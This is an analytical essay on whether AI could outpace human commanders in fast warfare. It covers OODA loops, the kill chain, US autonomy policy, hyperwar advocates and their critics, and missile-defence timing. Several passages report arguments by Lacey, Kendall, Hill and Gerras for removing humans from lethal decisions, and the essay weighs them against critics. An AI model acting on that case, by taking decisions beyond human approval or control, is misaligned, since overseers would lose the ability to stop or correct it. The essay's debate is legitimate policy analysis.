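# Whether machine minds could outpace human judgement in fast combat, and what that would mean for human control of war

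## Fast engagements, decision loops and degrees of human control

Armed forces already use software to find and rank targets and, in some weapons, to fire at them. Some military writers expect machines to go further and outthink human commanders in combat fought at machine speed, which some of them call hyperwar. If that happened, involving a person in a decision would only slow it down. Others reply that present systems cannot judge as experienced people do and that command in battle still needs human oversight. The two sides disagree about what people can usefully decide when fighting moves faster than they can think.

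A warship under missile attack is the clearest example. When several missiles cross the horizon towards the ship, a crew working by hand has to notice the tracks on a display, agree that they are missiles and not aircraft or false echoes, choose which to shoot at first and with which weapon, and give the order. An automated defence goes through the same steps using the same radar data. If the missiles arrive before the crew has finished, only the automated defence can respond in time, however good the crew's decision would have been. How often that happens depends on the missiles' speed and the range at which the radar detects them.

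American policy makes an exception for this case. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. Its exemptions include supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than the defenders can handle. The exemption covers local defence against objects such as missiles, not people, and an operator must be able to stop the system.

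The missile attack is a single engagement, meaning one exchange of fire, or of electronic or cyber attack, from the detection of a target or threat to the result. A missile defence has one narrow job in that engagement, while the fleet's commander has to work out what the enemy intends, where to send ships and aircraft, and whether to fight that day. The wider question is whether machines could come to do the commander's work too, faster than any person, and whether it would then still be worth waiting for a human to decide.

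### Boyd's loop

Much of the argument about speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who died in 1997. Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, or OODA loop. On a warship, observing means picking up radar tracks, orienting means working out what they are and what they imply, deciding means choosing a response, and acting means firing it. The result changes the situation and the cycle starts again. The enemy is going through the same cycle. If one side keeps finishing first, the slower side keeps acting on a situation that no longer exists. Boyd called this operating inside the adversary's loop. He wanted to leave the opponent too doubtful and confused to cope with events as they unfolded.

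INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, complained that people often reduce Boyd's work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", although Boyd hated over-simplification. In *Shaping and Adapting*, a Marine Corps thesis, Tremblay blamed the same misreading for a growing emphasis on absolute speed and efficiency at the expense of relative speed and effectiveness.

Boyd's *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026), a reissue of briefing slides from the 1980s, treats orientation as the most important part of the decision loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Orientation means the images and impressions through which a person takes in the world, which come from inheritance, culture, earlier experience and whatever is happening at the time. A crew that expects an airliner on a certain track will tend to read an ambiguous radar echo as an airliner,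 while a crew that expects an attack may read the same echo as hostile and shoot the airliner down. If either crew's expectation is wrong, going through the loop faster will only make it reach the mistake sooner.

Boyd also doubted that equipment was the way to gain speed. After failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and Desert One, the abortive 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, the institutional response had been more sensors, computers and satellites. Boyd put his faith in people who had been through the same variety of situations together, trusted one another and so needed to say little. One of his examples comes from Martin van Creveld's history *Command in War*. In the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, General Gavish sometimes listened in on his subordinates' radio networks, and by his own account he once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle forming at a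 brigadier's headquarters. Quicker decisions based on that impression would have made things worse.

A side can gain time by slowing the enemy's decisions as well as by speeding up its own. According to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, uncertainty and doubt make an opponent's decisions slower and worse because they prolong the orientation phase. So for a machine in the decision loop, as for a headquarters, speed matters, but so does keeping an accurate picture of the battle while the enemy tries to distort it.

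### The kill chain and the human's place in it

The OODA loop describes a contest between two sides. The kill chain is narrower and covers the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) lists its core steps as identifying, tracking and engaging. Software can perform some of these steps while people perform others. The common terms for human control mostly describe who controls the last step before the weapon fires.

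A human is *in the loop* when each action needs human approval, even if the human does not steer the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves to a target that an operator has picked.

A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes a defence that fires at incoming rockets immediately, with an operator on the loop. If something as large as an aircraft enters the airspace, the system leaves the targeting decision to the operator, who is then *in the loop*.

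*Out of the loop* means that no human can intervene in time. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar emitters. Just Security says it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. People still decide when and where to launch such a weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" concerns those wider choices and does not require manual control.

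The official American categories do not exactly match the three loop positions. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input, which includes weapons with a human on the loop. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the engagement is over before anyone could press the stop button, the human is out of the loop. Sailors watching an automated missile defence could therefore be on the loop or out of it, depending on how many seconds they have.

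The degree of human control also depends on how people choose to use a weapon. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, can run a whole mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop.

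A human's approval can also be out of date by the time a weapon attacks. The American directive lets an operator select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole type of tank. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A human approved the formation as a target, but it is uncertain whether that approval still holds for drones searching the area for single tanks.

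In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the new text describes a move from humans starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and allows that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine looks ahead. A White House memorandum has separately ordered a review of the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

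### From the engagement to the decision for war

The officers on the ship exercise tactical command, directing forces within battles and engagements. A higher headquarters plans the campaign, deciding which battles to seek, in what order and with what forces. A government decides whether to be at war. The time available for decisions usually increases at each level. An engagement may allow seconds or minutes, campaign planners tend to have days or longer, and a government can often wait at least overnight before deciding. An argument for machines based on speed alone is therefore strongest within the engagement and weaker at each level above it. Warning of a nuclear attack is an exception, because it could leave a head of government with minutes to decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons.

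Many decisions that look quick in battle are the last step of a slower planning process. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) describes how US Army and Marine Corps staffs prepare "decision points", moments in an operation when they expect the commander to make a key choice. The staff works out courses of action beforehand, each a complete option for the mission with its forces, routes, timing and risks. It then makes a table showing which events would call for which choice. During the operation, the commander compares incoming reports with the table.

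This matters for human control because a decision results from a process, and software can enter that process early. If a program sorts the reports or drafts the options, it has influenced the outcome before the commander approves anything. The essay compares this to a cook who uses chilli powder instead of nutmeg, which changes the dinner well before anyone eats it. A human can therefore be in the loop for every strike and still be choosing from options that a machine drafted.

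### Intuition, deliberation and the machine mind

Deliberation is slow, step-by-step reasoning that compares options and their consequences. Intuition is fast judgement by recognition, and the person cannot explain the steps. According to Medical Xpress (2013), people who deliberate are aware of the intermediate steps and the effort, while intuition feels fluent and familiar because a cue triggers the response directly.

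The idea that intuition is recognition comes from Herbert Simon, an American psychologist and economist who helped found AI research. Simon drew on studies of chess. Strong players spot promising moves almost at once, and Adriaan de Groot, and later Simon and William Chase, traced this to pattern matching against memories of up to 100,000 positions. A cue on the board gives access to a memory, which supplies the move. Simon thought intuition was nothing more than this and that a computer could do it too, and he modelled it with simple if–then rules. He also did not think intuition and analysis were rivals. A chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once moves quickly and hardly looks ahead, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament, where there is time to analyse.

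Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and persistent critic of AI, agreed with Simon that intuition is a mark of expertise, but they agreed on little else. According to the psychologist Gobet, they differed over how much experts search through possibilities and whether experts intuitively grasp a situation as a whole or analyse it into parts. Gobet finds empirical weaknesses in both theories. Their disagreement matters for machines because a skill that consists of stored patterns and cues is easier to build into a machine than one that does not.

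Recognition also depends on experience. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, concluded that an intuitive judgement should be assessed by how predictable the setting is and how much opportunity the person had to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide. An operator who has practised against thousands of similar missile attacks is well placed on both counts, unlike a general who meets an unfamiliar enemy for the first time.

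People in this debate use "AI" for different kinds of system, and evidence about one may have little bearing on another. A trained controller learns through extensive practice in simulation to turn sensor readings directly into actions, such as movements of a fighter aircraft's stick. It can react in a small fraction of a second but gives no reasons. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text piece by piece. It can compare courses of action and argue for one, but longer reasoning takes more time.

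The machine mind is a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across all the thinking that command requires. It is close to what Zweibelson calls general AI, which would have to equal people at any task while circumstances keep changing. He contrasts it with narrow AI, which may beat the best human at chess but breaks down if someone changes the rules. In 2023 he put general AI decades away, if it is possible at all, but he made that forecast before much of the recent progress in language models.

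### Quicker thoughts, more thoughts, better judgement

Writers who predict that machine minds will outpace commanders often have several advantages in mind. One is faster thought. Zweibelson quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a human brain emulated on fast hardware, which at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Such a mind could do more thinking before a missile arrives, even if it were no cleverer than the person it copies.

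Many copies of a machine mind could also run at the same time, so a hundred copies could each work through a different course of action while a human staff works through three. This helps most when the problem divides into independent parts. If each step needs the result of the one before, the extra copies have to wait. A person or a machine must also still weigh the hundred answers and choose.

Better judgement is separate from speed. A machine mind that had it would choose the better course of action more often than a commander given the same reports and the same time, and it would keep that advantage when there was time to spare. A government that can take a week over a decision would have no reason to hand it to a machine that was merely faster, but might have reason to hand it to one with better judgement, if anyone could establish that its judgement was better. On the ship, speed matters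 more, because a limited system that reacts in time is more useful than a captain with better judgement who reacts too late.

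## The argument that human commanders become a liability, and its critics

Missile defence is an easy case for automation because the job is narrow and human crews are too slow. Over the past 25 years, some military writers have extended the same reasoning to commanders. They expect fighting to become so fast and complicated that a human commander would delay decisions without improving them, and the slower side would lose.

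### From Adams to hyperwar

Adams (2001) argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, published the article more than a decade before the advances in machine learning that later writers rely on, and listed it again in 2011.

Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, traced back to the 1960s the claim that human performance would matter much less in future combat, and thought reports of human obsolescence were exaggerated. These older forecasts are a reason to ask what a particular machine can do before planning a war around it, but they do not refute the newer ones, because the machines of the 1960s could do very little of a commander's thinking.

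In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, gave the idea its best-known name, hyperwar. In their article "On Hyperwar", they imagined swarms of autonomous weapons fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. According to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), these weapons find weak points in their targets and exploit them in real time, independently of human decisions. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes a definition under which people make hardly any of the decisions in the OODA loop.

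In an extract from their work published by the defence magazine FORCE India, Allen and Husain expected two gains from automating decisions. The first is speed, as the OODA loop would shrink to a near-instantaneous response. The second is concurrency, or carrying out many actions at once, which would help even if each machine decision took as long as a human one.

Husain and Allen expected people to keep some role in war, but wrote of minimising human decision-making in "the vast majority of processes" that war requires. In NDU Press (2021), Husain still described hyperwar as automation that would eventually minimise human control over most decisions. He had a commercial interest in the forecast, though that does not affect whether it is right.

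### The battlefield singularity

Chinese military writers were working on a similar idea, partly from studying American programmes. *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania's 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, who expected a "singularity" in combat. At that point, human thought could no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and the tempo of the fighting. Kania judged that the PLA valued cooperation between people and machines and probably worried about keeping machines under control, but thought it might be less reluctant than other armed forces to take humans out of the loop for an advantage.

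The idea was a minority view in a larger sample. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, surveyed 52 articles that Chinese outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most writers expected people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over them in tactical fighting. Many drew on Marxist and Maoist teaching and called humans the decisive factor in war. They argued that people would still design and manage the machines, that war is a conflict between human wills, and that machines could not copy a commander's ingenuity. One writer warned that total machine autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

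A minority thought machines would eventually replace people completely. One of them predicted that humans would come to support machines' decisions, the reverse of the current arrangement. The same writer took AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a sign that neural networks would push people out of the loop. AlphaGo is weak evidence for that because Go has fixed rules, the players take turns and both can see the whole board, whereas an enemy commander hides forces and does not wait for a turn.

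The survey is a better guide to what Chinese officers were discussing than to what the PLA will build. Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that the articles may not represent official policy. More than two-thirds of them came from the army's official newspaper, whose writers may have reasons to repeat Maoist doctrine whatever they privately think of machines.

### Kendall, Hill and Gerras

American officials have taken different public positions on this. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that AI would make commanders' decisions faster and better, and that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force". Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in a jet flown by AI in 2024, was much closer to Allen and Husain: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall accepted that people could watch what the AI was doing, but thought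 that a side whose people tried to intervene would also lose.

A supervisor in Kendall's arrangement is on the loop, able to stop the system, but doing so would lose the battle. The ability to stop it could still be worth having, because if a system begins firing at airliners, stopping it is better than winning the engagement. But the supervisor would have to distinguish such a failure from a sound decision that looks strange, and do so at the machine's pace.

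Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, developed this argument in three essays in 2024. The first questioned whether human intuition is as good as officers believe. In the second, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they argued that human approval will break down under the load of decisions in a high-intensity war. In the third, *Beyond Belief*, which is about competition between states, they urged the United States to take the lead in developing "empowered military AI", which would make lethal decisions independently, because its rivals are likely to build such systems anyway. *Beyond Intuition*, an accompanying podcast with Hill, Gerras and Spahr, summarises the argument: "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose."

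### Lacey's last order

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, took the argument furthest in *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He predicted that in wars after 2030 AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that a country that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose.

Lacey's argument depends on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would do every cognitive task at least as well as people and so count as a machine mind. He expects it by 2035 at the latest, a date he gets by doubling the longest forecast from the heads of AI companies. He then says the date hardly matters to war planners, because recorded exercises, tests and thousands of simulations will yield an AI at or near that level for war alone, which "may arrive before Christmas". He offers much less support for this second claim,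 though his argument depends on it if AGI is late. An enemy may behave differently from the forces in the exercises the system learns from.

Lacey's opening battle begins with millions of software agents attacking enemy networks and repairing their own. Thousands of swarms follow, each with thousands of drones. Some drones are meant to get shot down and report what hit them. Agents travel with the swarms in case communications fail, and each can make decisions within its assigned authority unless a higher-level agent overrules it. In one example, a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 attacking the first, and a tactical agent reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. In another, losses in the Taiwan Strait become so heavy that higher-level agents bring in forces from other regions or abandon operations there.

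Reassigning drones is a tactical decision, while giving up in the Taiwan Strait would be a decision about the whole campaign and perhaps the war. Lacey does not explain why people could not take an hour to make that second decision. He writes of an OODA loop that lasts microseconds, but drones and ships would still need time to travel.

Lacey leaves two tasks to people. He says humans must make the decision to start a war, because false alarms have already brought the world close to nuclear war. Commanders would also give the AI their intent, a document of perhaps tens of thousands of pages that explains what they want and which moral limits apply. Teams of people and AI would write it in peacetime, testing options in thousands of simulations. Once the war starts, it would be the only order commanders give.

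Requiring a human decision to start a war is hard to reconcile with the rest of Lacey's plan. Lacey also wants forces to defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy attacks, since otherwise they might lose the first battles before the president could decide. Software would then have to determine whether an attack had begun. If it mistook a false alarm for an attack, it would start a war that no person had chosen, which is what requiring a human decision was supposed to prevent.

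### The argument step by step

With the scenarios removed, the case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines judge faster than people.
2. Machines judge at least as well as people.
3. Speed decides the fight.
4. Rivals will remove the human from their own decisions.
5. Therefore a force that keeps a human in its decisions will lose.

The claim that rivals will remove their human commanders matters far more to tactical command than to missile defence. The argument does not need this claim for a ship under missile attack, which has the same time to respond whether or not a person approved the launch. In a contest between two headquarters, however, a side needs only to be quicker than its opponent. If both keep a human commander, both are slow and neither gains an advantage.

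The premise about quality also depends on the time available. The machine's decision should be compared with the one a commander could reach before the deadline, which may be much worse than the same commander's decision after an hour's thought. Hill and Gerras use a version of this point. They are willing to suppose that people are better at deciding, but reply that the setting also matters, and that people decide badly in a fast, AI-driven kill chain.

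The conclusion that human commanders become a liability applies, if it holds, only to humans whose input during the fighting slows it down. Lacey's commanders still influence every strike through the intent they wrote beforehand, but they take no part in the strike itself.

### The bottleneck

The official American approach, which Hill and Gerras call "humans with AI", is based on the idea that people and machines each have decision-making abilities the other lacks. The argument is that the two together have more abilities than either alone, so they will perform better. Hill and Gerras reject the step from more abilities to better performance, because including a person also adds a point where decisions have to wait.

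Hill and Gerras expect the number of decisions to grow because sensors produce more data, armed forces field more autonomous systems, and networks link those systems so that each choice affects others. The person making the decisions cannot slow the rate at which they arrive. Hill and Gerras compare the situation to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrapping chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt start eating them and stuffing them into their clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

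Suppose an officer spends 20 seconds reviewing each recommendation from a targeting program, and so clears 180 an hour. If 300 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 120 an hour. A recommendation that arrives after one hour waits 40 minutes. One that arrives after three hours waits two hours, by which time a targeted vehicle has probably gone. To keep up, the officer would have to cut each review to 12 seconds.

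One person falls behind when the recommendations per hour, multiplied by the seconds each review takes, exceed 3,600. Better software can make this worse by producing recommendations faster. Two officers taking 20 seconds per review could handle the 300 recommendations an hour with some time to spare, but 3,000 an hour would require 17 officers. If the decisions affect one another, as when two strikes need the same aircraft, the 17 must also consult each other. Hill and Gerras doubt that help will be available in the worst moments, when everyone is overloaded at once.

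Hill and Gerras say that people who can neither keep up nor get help will improvise, and they describe three ways of doing it. One is to bundle several recommendations into one approval. The officer in the example could approve 60 groups of five an hour, with a minute for each group, but that is still only 12 seconds per recommendation. Bundling saves effort only if the officer stops examining the recommendations separately. The officer is then supervising from on the loop in practice, although officially still in the loop for each recommendation.

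Another way is to defer to the machine. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli target-selection system, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like no more than "a stamp of approval". This user reviewed dozens of targets a day. At that pace, 60 reviews take 20 minutes, so a shortage of time may not fully explain the deference.

An overloaded officer might also change the system's settings without permission. If the officer lets the software handle 120 of the 300 recommendations by itself, the remaining 180 fit into the hour at 20 seconds each. This clears the queue, but no human looks at 40 per cent of the decisions. The officer could instead mark decisions as less urgent, allow more time for answers or display less information about each case. These changes reduce the officer's workload but may cause trouble elsewhere, for example if another unit is waiting for a strike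 that has been downgraded to routine.

Hill and Gerras argue from psychology and a few reported cases, without measurements of how fast recommendations arrive or how long people take to review them. They show how human approval could become empty, but not how often it would. The number of recommendations awaiting review also depends on how commanders set up the system. A commander could decide openly, before the battle, which recommendations need a person's approval, instead of leaving an overloaded officer to make that choice in secret. People would still no longer approve every strike under this arrangement.

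Hill and Gerras add a moral argument. They suggest that an AI built to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI that only advises. They cite hiring research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people saw job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. Something similar might happen with names on a target list, but hiring is very different from choosing whom to kill. The research also compares people advised by an algorithm with people advised by a human, so it does not show that a machine deciding alone would be kinder.

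### Whether machines judge as well as commanders

Most critics accept that machines process information faster than humans but dispute that they judge as well. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, starts from Boyd's emphasis on orientation. A program that learns patterns from past data can work well when the future resembles the past. But war provides few repeated cases, and its participants try to break any pattern. There is hardly any real data on nuclear war, so a program would have to learn from simulations of how frightened governments might behave. Johnson thinks commanders cope better with new situations because they can infer the most likely explanation from little evidence and reflect on their own thinking. He admits that human mental shortcuts produce biases and blind spots.

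He is unimpressed by successes in games, because programs that play *StarCraft II* or fly simulated dogfights have clear goals and fixed rules, while a real opponent will try to change the rules. The doctrine of the Marine Corps, where Allen spent his career, expresses a similar doubt. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* argues against hyperwar by quoting its statement that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" and also takes creative ability, which comes from experience, education and intelligence.

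Johnson's point about unfamiliar situations is a good one, but it also applies to people. Kahneman and Klein found that intuition deserves trust only in settings regular enough to learn from, which a new kind of war is not. Johnson was also writing in 2022, mainly about programs that learn from fixed sets of data. The limits of the systems of 2022 cannot settle whether later ones handle new situations better than a trained officer, which has to be tested.

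Hill and Gerras propose testing AI against human experts in simulated battles with high uncertainty, where it would have to "be better than the best". Before concluding that AI cannot meet that standard, they would want honest effort, probably over decades, and spending of hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions. A planner who waited for that result would in the meantime be acting on their forecast, whatever the early tests found. Simulations also cannot answer part of Johnson's objection, because a simulated enemy can surprise the machine only in ways that the simulation's designers thought of or its software can generate.

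Lacey concedes that AGI systems may be brittle and fail in situations outside their training data, and he concludes that the United States still needs a well-trained conventional force. Such a failure might come in the first hours of a war, which weakens the case for removing the people who could notice it.

### Prediction and judgement about aims

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), object on different grounds. They treat AI as a technology for prediction, broadly meaning filling in missing information. They use "judgement" to mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much. They argue that as prediction becomes easier, people use more of it, and the judgement that has to accompany it becomes more valuable. On this view, AI makes human judgement about aims more important in war.

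A better program can give the warship a more accurate probability, but people still have to judge how much worse one harm is than the other. Suppose a program reports a 90 per cent chance that an approaching track is a missile and a 10 per cent chance that it is an airliner, and that firing always destroys the track. Holding fire risks a hit on the ship nine times in ten, while firing risks killing the passengers one time in ten. To minimise expected harm, the ship should fire unless shooting down an airliner is more than nine times as bad as taking the hit. If a better program raised the 90 per cent to 99, the threshold would rise to 99 times as bad.

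Johnson gives a medical example with the same structure. NATO's transformation command has worked with Johns Hopkins University on a program to help decide which casualties should receive care first. After a bombing that wounds both soldiers and civilians, such a program could estimate who is likely to survive. But deciding whether badly wounded civilians should be treated after soldiers requires a judgement about values, however accurate those estimates become.

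A strong reply is that people can make these comparisons in advance. A navy can decide before a ship sails how much risk to an airliner it will accept, and the software can apply the rule in a fraction of a second. Lacey's document of intent is the most extreme version of this idea. He agrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay that human judgement is important, enough to want officers to study war more deeply than any earlier staff. Goldfarb and Lindsay could be right that human judgement will matter more, even if nobody should exercise it during the engagement.

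How well the reply works depends on how much can change after the rules are written. A missile defence has few kinds of target and few possible actions, but the aim of a campaign may change because an ally has left the war or the enemy has offered talks. Tens of thousands of pages could cover many such events, but the more cases the authors add, the harder it is to check how they interact. Johnson makes a related point by quoting the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that good generals make fine plans and also understand that "events will not conform to them". Lacey calls the plan a living document and expects updates as new systems and enemy capabilities appear, but his commanders still give only one order for the war.

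### Whether speed decides, and whether people must be slow

Johnson also disputes that the side with the faster loop wins. He argues that concentrating on tactical speed hides the strategic consequences of tactical actions. An engagement that a machine wins in seconds can widen a war that the government was trying to contain. Lacey's own account also weakens the premise, because it suggests that speed might decide the first engagements without settling the result. He accepts that the loser of the opening battle may refuse to give up, or that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins. The war then continues in more traditional terms, with soldiers on the ground.

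Armed forces have long used mission command to act faster without machines. A senior commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves junior leaders to decide how to achieve it. A platoon leader who understands the purpose can act at once instead of asking for permission. Boyd, whom Johnson quotes, thought that the quick rhythm of lower levels had to work within the slower rhythm of higher ones, or the force would lose its cohesion. Lacey's software agents, which act within a commander's intent, mechanise this method. The disagreement is over whether the junior decision-makers can be people. People are often too slow to decide in a missile attack, but a battalion choosing a route has more time.

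Anthony King, a British scholar of war, argues in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that AI supports command and does not replace it. In a passage quoted by Hill and Gerras, King expects AI to let commanders "perceive the battlespace to a hitherto unachievable depth, speed and resolution". If he is right, commanders with AI will decide faster than before, and comparing a machine with an unaided human is misleading.

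Hill and Gerras would answer with the conveyor belt analogy. Better software shows commanders more but also gives them more to decide, so they gain only if faster decisions save more time than the extra decisions take. In the example, halving the review time to 10 seconds lets the officer clear 360 recommendations an hour. If the software also doubles arrivals from 300 to 600 an hour, the backlog grows by 240 an hour, twice as fast as before. King's account is a better fit for a headquarters that uses AI to prepare a few large decisions than for an officer who approves hundreds of small ones.

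Both sides cite the sociologist Charles Perrow. He distinguished loosely coupled systems, which leave time to recover when a part fails, from tightly coupled ones, in which one failure quickly causes others. Hill and Gerras argue that an AI-driven force is tightly coupled, so an officer who quietly changes a setting can set off failures far away. They therefore want fewer people improvising inside it. Johnson uses the same theory to warn that fast, connected algorithms could turn a small error into a large accident, and he wants people there to deal with it. Both dangers can be real at once. Removing people would stop them improvising, but it would also remove pauses in which someone might have noticed that the software was wrong.

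### What rivals will do

Whether machines judge faster or better than people and how often speed decides an engagement are empirical questions. Researchers can measure the speed and quality of judgement with clocks, simulations and contests, and can study how often speed is decisive in exercises and past battles, although nobody can yet test a machine mind in this way. What rivals will do is a different matter, because it depends on choices they have not made and may not have planned.

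Hill and Gerras give several reasons for expecting Russia and China to remove the human. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations and may run short of soldiers. Authoritarian governments also fear coups, and machines would not stage one. Each side is likely to fear that the other will get ahead, so the wish to keep up may outweigh reservations about lethal machines. Allen and Husain made a related argument in 2018 in the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*. They wrote that the balance had depended largely on relative size and that AI and autonomous systems would disrupt that calculation.

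A ruler who fears disloyal officers may also fear software that nobody can fully predict or that an enemy might corrupt. Kania thought the PLA was probably concerned about controllability, and the Chinese writers in the CNA survey discussed attacks on data and current AI's inability to respond to new situations. A shortage of soldiers is a reason to build more drones, but it does not by itself require removing the few people who command them.

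Hill and Gerras's appeal to simple game theory depends on the other premises. If machine command is faster than human command and at least as good, and speed wins, each side does better by removing the human, whatever the other side does. But if machine command is fast and unreliable, a side that adopts it may lose to a slower opponent who learns how to trick it. Some of the Chinese writers in the survey saw working out how to trick the machines as a task for people. One argued that every weapon has an "Achilles heel" and that human ingenuity matters in finding it in the enemy's machines.

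Rivals will also act on what they believe about AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. A government that overestimates its systems could remove its commanders too early, leaving its forces fast but fragile. Its opponents might be wrong to copy it, but they would still need defences quick enough to survive its first attack.

The published Chinese writing best fits a partial version of the premise. In the survey by Pollpeter and Kerrigan, most writers wanted people to keep command at the strategic level and accepted limited human control in tactical fighting. Two of them described people deploying the weapons, choosing targets, assigning missions and defining success, with the weapons then carrying out reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment by themselves. An American force that required a person to approve each shot might be too slow against such weapons. That would not mean it had to hand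 a campaign to a machine, because on this account the Chinese commander would still be human.

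## How much time an engagement allows, and how fast people and machines think

The claims that machines judge faster than people and that speed decides the fight both depend on how long an engagement lasts. For a ship under missile attack, we can roughly estimate this from the missile's speed and the distance at which radar can first detect it. The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile until it is close. A radar 16 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 km away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 83 seconds later. At 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it arrives in about 29 seconds.

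The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, interceptors average 800 metres a second, and the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 4 km from the ship. These figures do not describe a real ship.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection until the missile is 4 km away | 70 | 25 |
| Tracking | −10 | −10 |
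| Interceptor's flight to 4 km | −5 | −5 |
| Left for the decision | 55 | 10 |

The captain may also want a second shot in case the first misses, with five seconds in between to check the result. The first interceptor then has to meet the missile ten seconds earlier and farther from the ship. Against the slower missile, this cuts the decision time from 55 seconds to 41. Against the faster one, the first interceptor would have to leave the ship about a second before the radar detected the missile. Neither a human nor a machine could decide that early, so the ship would have to fire two interceptors together.

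Detecting the missile earlier helps much more than deciding faster. A radar on an aircraft at 1,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 138 km, which would give the ship 163 seconds against the faster missile instead of 29. An instant decision would save only the 10 seconds that the table allows for deciding.

### Human reaction and choice

People respond fastest when they expect a signal and have only one possible response. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted delays in the monitor and mouse. They estimated that people needed about 131 milliseconds to detect the bull's-eye and spent most of the rest moving a finger.

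Choosing between responses takes longer. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick sat at ten lamps, with a key under each finger, and pressed the matching key whenever a lamp lit up. His reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps in use. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick’s Law for HCI?*, a review for designers of computer interfaces, give the usual form of Hick's law:

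T = a + b × log₂ n

T is the reaction time, n is the number of equally likely choices, and a and b are constants that researchers measure for each task. The logarithm measures the choice in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, two bits a choice among four, and three bits a choice among eight. In Hick's experiment b was about 200 milliseconds, so going from two lamps to eight added about 400 milliseconds to the reaction time.

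Hick's law applies to simple tasks of about one to four bits, and practice can almost remove the delay from having more choices. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, after more than 75,000 trials people responded almost as quickly when there were 1,023 possible signals as when there were 31. A drilled operator with a fixed response to each kind of track could therefore pick the right button in about a second, well within the 10 seconds left against the faster missile. Most of the time would go on working out what the track is. Hick's law cannot predict how long that takes, because it is unclear whether the law covers tasks that need much more decision-making.

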